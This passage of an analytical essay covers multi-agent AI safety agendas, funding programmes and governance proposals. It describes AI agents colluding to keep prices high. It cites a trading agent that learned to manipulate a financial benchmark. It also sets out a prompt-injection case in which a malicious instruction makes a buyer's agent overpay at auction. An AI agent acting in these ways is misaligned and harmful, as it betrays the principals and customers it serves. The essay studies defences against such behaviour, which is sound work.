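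### Contracts between agents

Scaling Trust, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the best funded of these efforts, with nearly £50 million. It uses mostly cryptographic methods toward an economic aim, which is to let agents make secure "contracts" with one another at scale without an intermediary.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects that build open-source tools. One, Dovetail, designs interaction protocols automatically, and another hides watermarks in robots' movements. Two other teams work on theory, including models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA will test the tools in a competition called the Arena, where agents face open-ended tasks and attacks.

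Reliable commitments could prevent many failures between agents, but they can also help a cartel. In the invented example of two sellers, each would earn 10 if both charged high prices and only 5 if both charged low ones, yet low prices were the only equilibrium in a single week.

Now suppose each seller delegates to a program that can read its rival's code. Both use the same program, which charges the high price if the rival's code is identical to its own and the low price otherwise. Each seller earns 10. A seller that switches to a program with different code faces a low price, so it can earn at most 5. High prices are now an equilibrium even in a single week. Economists have known of such "program equilibria" since at least 2004.

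Language models make this harder, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will do by reading its code. Checkable proofs might eventually solve this problem. A marketplace that adopted them would have to decide which commitments sellers may make.

### Research that companies won't pay for

In June 2026 Google DeepMind announced the joint funding call with Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic organisation), the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The full agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, names *Distributional AGI Safety*, ARIA's programme and the report by Hammond and colleagues as its inspirations. It has four priority areas:

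- Sandboxes and testbeds: realistic, reproducible environments in which advanced agents interact for long periods with tools, memory and economic constraints.
- The science of agent networks: how a population's behaviour depends on its size, variety and connections, and whether it can change suddenly.
- Agent infrastructure: tests and improvements of existing systems for identity, reputation and commitment. The funders think it is less practical to replace protocols that companies already use.
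- Oversight and control: ways to detect collusion, trace failures and intervene. This area includes mechanism design, circuit breakers and deciding what information each agent should see.

Applicants also have to pass an economic test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* asks whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. A tool that stops thieves from hijacking a retailer's agent would probably fail, since retailers will pay for it. A tool that shows whether five retailers' agents are colluding would probably pass, because it benefits customers and may cost the retailers money. The test should therefore direct the grants towards bad equilibria and externalities, where ordinary security spending is weakest.

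The funders exclude some of the standard work of both communities. They won't fund security research on defending individual agents against malicious instructions, and they fund economic research on simple repeated games or auctions only if applicants credibly show how the results would extend to realistic agents. A proposal to rerun the two-firm market experiments described earlier would have to show this. The funders also exclude solutions that need one party to control every agent, which is the first of the three tiers that Reid and colleagues distinguish.

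Two other exclusions are more debatable. One is inequality between people whose agents differ in ability, although in Anthropic's Project Deal, people with a weaker model got worse prices without noticing. The other is purely policy-oriented work, and grantees may not lobby. Those limits are normal for charitable money, but they mean someone else will have to turn a successful experiment into a rule.

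Projects last one or two years. They can receive up to $300,000 in the lower tier or $1 million in the upper tier, so the full $10 million would cover ten projects at the upper limit. Companies can join a project but not lead it. Applications closed on August 8, and the funders planned to announce decisions in autumn 2026. No awards appeared to be public by early December, so substantial results are unlikely before late 2027.

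### Five actions for governance

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also worked on the policy side. With the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, it brought together 40 experts at a 2026 conference in Paris. In September it released a memo based on the workshop, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises its five actions:

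- Identify: create standard agent identifiers and registries of models.
- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude.
- Monitor: watch agents continuously, with automatic containment that works as fast as they do.
- Report: share incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and procurement standards to reward responsible behaviour.

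Security teams already do versions of the first four items on the list. The fifth borrows from economics, but its three examples all target companies. None changes how agents trade with one another, as a batch auction or a fee on redundant data would. The focus on companies makes the list easier for governments to act on, since they already have liability law and buy a lot of software.

Procurement may be the most promising of the three because it gives suppliers a financial reason to follow a checklist. Suppose a multi-agent test costs a supplier $50,000, and a government contract that requires the test would earn it $200,000 in profit. The supplier will pay for the test even if it sees no other benefit.

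Bieńkiewicz, who posted the summary, had already proposed parts of the list in the 2025 Tech Policy Press essay that compared agents to ships: model registries, system identifiers and central incident reporting. According to AI Frontiers, the August 2026 workshop on registering agents discussed a more direct restriction, limiting what agents can do inside financial systems so that a rogue agent can't easily acquire large sums.

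On September 10 the Cooperative AI Foundation held an online seminar about who should carry out the five actions. The foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) lists Sebastian Hallensleben among the panellists. He chairs JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that works on European AI standards. His participation gives the researchers a contact on the relevant committee, but it doesn't commit the committee to anything.

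| Agenda | Starting point | What it borrows | Who took part | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Cooperation and conflict | Security, as one risk factor | Cooperative AI Foundation | A taxonomy that later agendas use |
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2025–26 | Threats among agents | Incentive design, public goods | Academics and OWASP contributors | A definition, a threat taxonomy and open problems |
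| Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026 | Security of agent systems | Social norms, law | CSIRO and the University of New South Wales | A four-layer framework |
| Scaling Trust | Cryptography | Contracts and commitments | ARIA and the teams it funds | Seven tool projects and two theory teams |
| Joint funding call, 2026 | Whole populations of agents | Both security and mechanism design | Five funders, including a major AI developer | A research agenda, with no public awards |
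| Paris memo, 2026 | Governance | Liability, insurance, procurement | 40 experts at the workshop | Five recommended actions |

### Has anything become a rule?

No standard or marketplace has clearly adopted a population-level rule from these agendas so far. The nearest developments are modest. Singapore's voluntary framework mentions unintended coordination, A2A now has signed agent cards, and NIST has proposed controls for multi-agent systems but has not published them. None can confidently be credited to the research programmes. OWASP may be the quickest route to adoption, since some of its contributors helped write *Open Challenges* and it can publish guidance without a government's approval.

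The agendas themselves partly predict slow adoption. Suppose a shared registry costs a shop $1,000 a year and saves it $5 for every other member. Joining pays only if there are more than 200 other members, so the first shop has no reason to join. A dominant platform could solve this by enrolling everyone, but it would then control who can enter the market. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues see this as a dilemma for both identity registries and agent protocols.

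They also think voluntary frameworks are unlikely to give adequate protection when one insecure participant can endanger the rest. Regulators usually concentrate on the largest firms, which doesn't help if the insecure participant is small. This conclusion is a little too pessimistic, because trustworthy audits might be enough in such cases, as the calculation with 50 registry operators suggested. Audits would not be enough for colluding sellers, who gain by continuing to collude.

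### What still divides the communities

Security engineers plan for the worst attacker, while mechanism designers plan for participants with particular goals. At a 10% chance of detection, as calculated earlier, a stake of just over $2,000 deters a violation that gains $200. But if a rival marketplace would gain $10,000 by ruining this one's reputation, deterring it would take a stake of more than $100,000, which would drive away most honest sellers. An economist might reasonably accept the risk of sabotage, while a security engineer would look for a way to block the harmful act.

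The distinction between attackers and participants can also disappear. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Shearer and colleagues in which a trading agent trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. In contrast, Reid and colleagues leave out cases where a principal breaks the rules it has agreed to, although a mechanism designer would start with those cases.

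A second difference is that security standards rely on checklists, while market and mechanism design studies equilibria. An auditor needs questions with a definite answer for one company, such as whether its agent keeps logs, but whether the agent takes part in a bad equilibrium depends on its rivals. To make this auditable, someone would have to fix a set of test rivals, a number of rounds and a maximum price relative to cost. The sandboxes in the joint call could provide the rivals and the number of rounds, but regulators or economists would still have to choose the price limit and revise it as costs changed.

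The two communities also accept different evidence. Security researchers need only one successful attack to show that a system is vulnerable, even if the previous 999 attempts failed, whereas an economist would learn almost nothing from one collusive market in 1,000 simulations. The more serious problem for policy is that a threat list based on incidents will leave out small overcharges that nobody notices.

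Existing tests don't bridge this gap well. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues find that cybersecurity benchmarks mostly record whether an attack succeeded, often against a defender that never adapts, and rarely measure unintended collusion. Newer benchmarks are better. TAMAS, for example, covers six kinds of attack on groups of agents, including impersonation and collusion. But Schroeder de Witt and colleagues know of no evaluation that measures the equivalent of systemic risk in finance, such as the risk created when many agents depend on one supplier.

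### Is it mechanism design under another name?

A sceptical economist could say that "multi-agent security" is mostly mechanism design with a new label. Its definition in *Open Challenges* includes designing environments that encourage useful collaboration and prevent "insecure emergent behaviors". That phrase would fit an economics textbook if "insecure" were changed to "undesirable". The agenda even counts bad equilibria that arise without any attacker as a security challenge. The label might do harm if it leads companies to give the problem to security staff who have never estimated a competitive price.

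Schroeder de Witt and colleagues answer that mechanism designers have mostly studied incentives in static settings, whereas AI agents already have behaviour learned in training and may act far from any equilibrium. This is true, but it could equally be a reason to improve mechanism design.

Mechanism design takes the participants' preferences as given, but an attacker can change the preferences an agent acts on. Suppose a buyer values a lamp at $60, and a malicious instruction convinces her agent that it is worth $600 to her. The attacker's accomplice bids $590 in a second-price auction. Her agent bids $600, wins, and pays $590. The auction worked as designed, since $600 was the agent's best bid given what it believed. Changing the auction's rules wouldn't recover her real valuation. A spending limit of $60 would have protected her, and a filter that caught the instruction might have too.

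Economists can respond that parts of this field are not new, because researchers have long studied auctions with fake or colluding bidders. That seems right, and the security label also adds little to the economics of tacit collusion and overused resources. But the criticism fails for hijacked agents and self-spreading instructions, because the defender has to protect the agents' goals before any incentive can work as intended.
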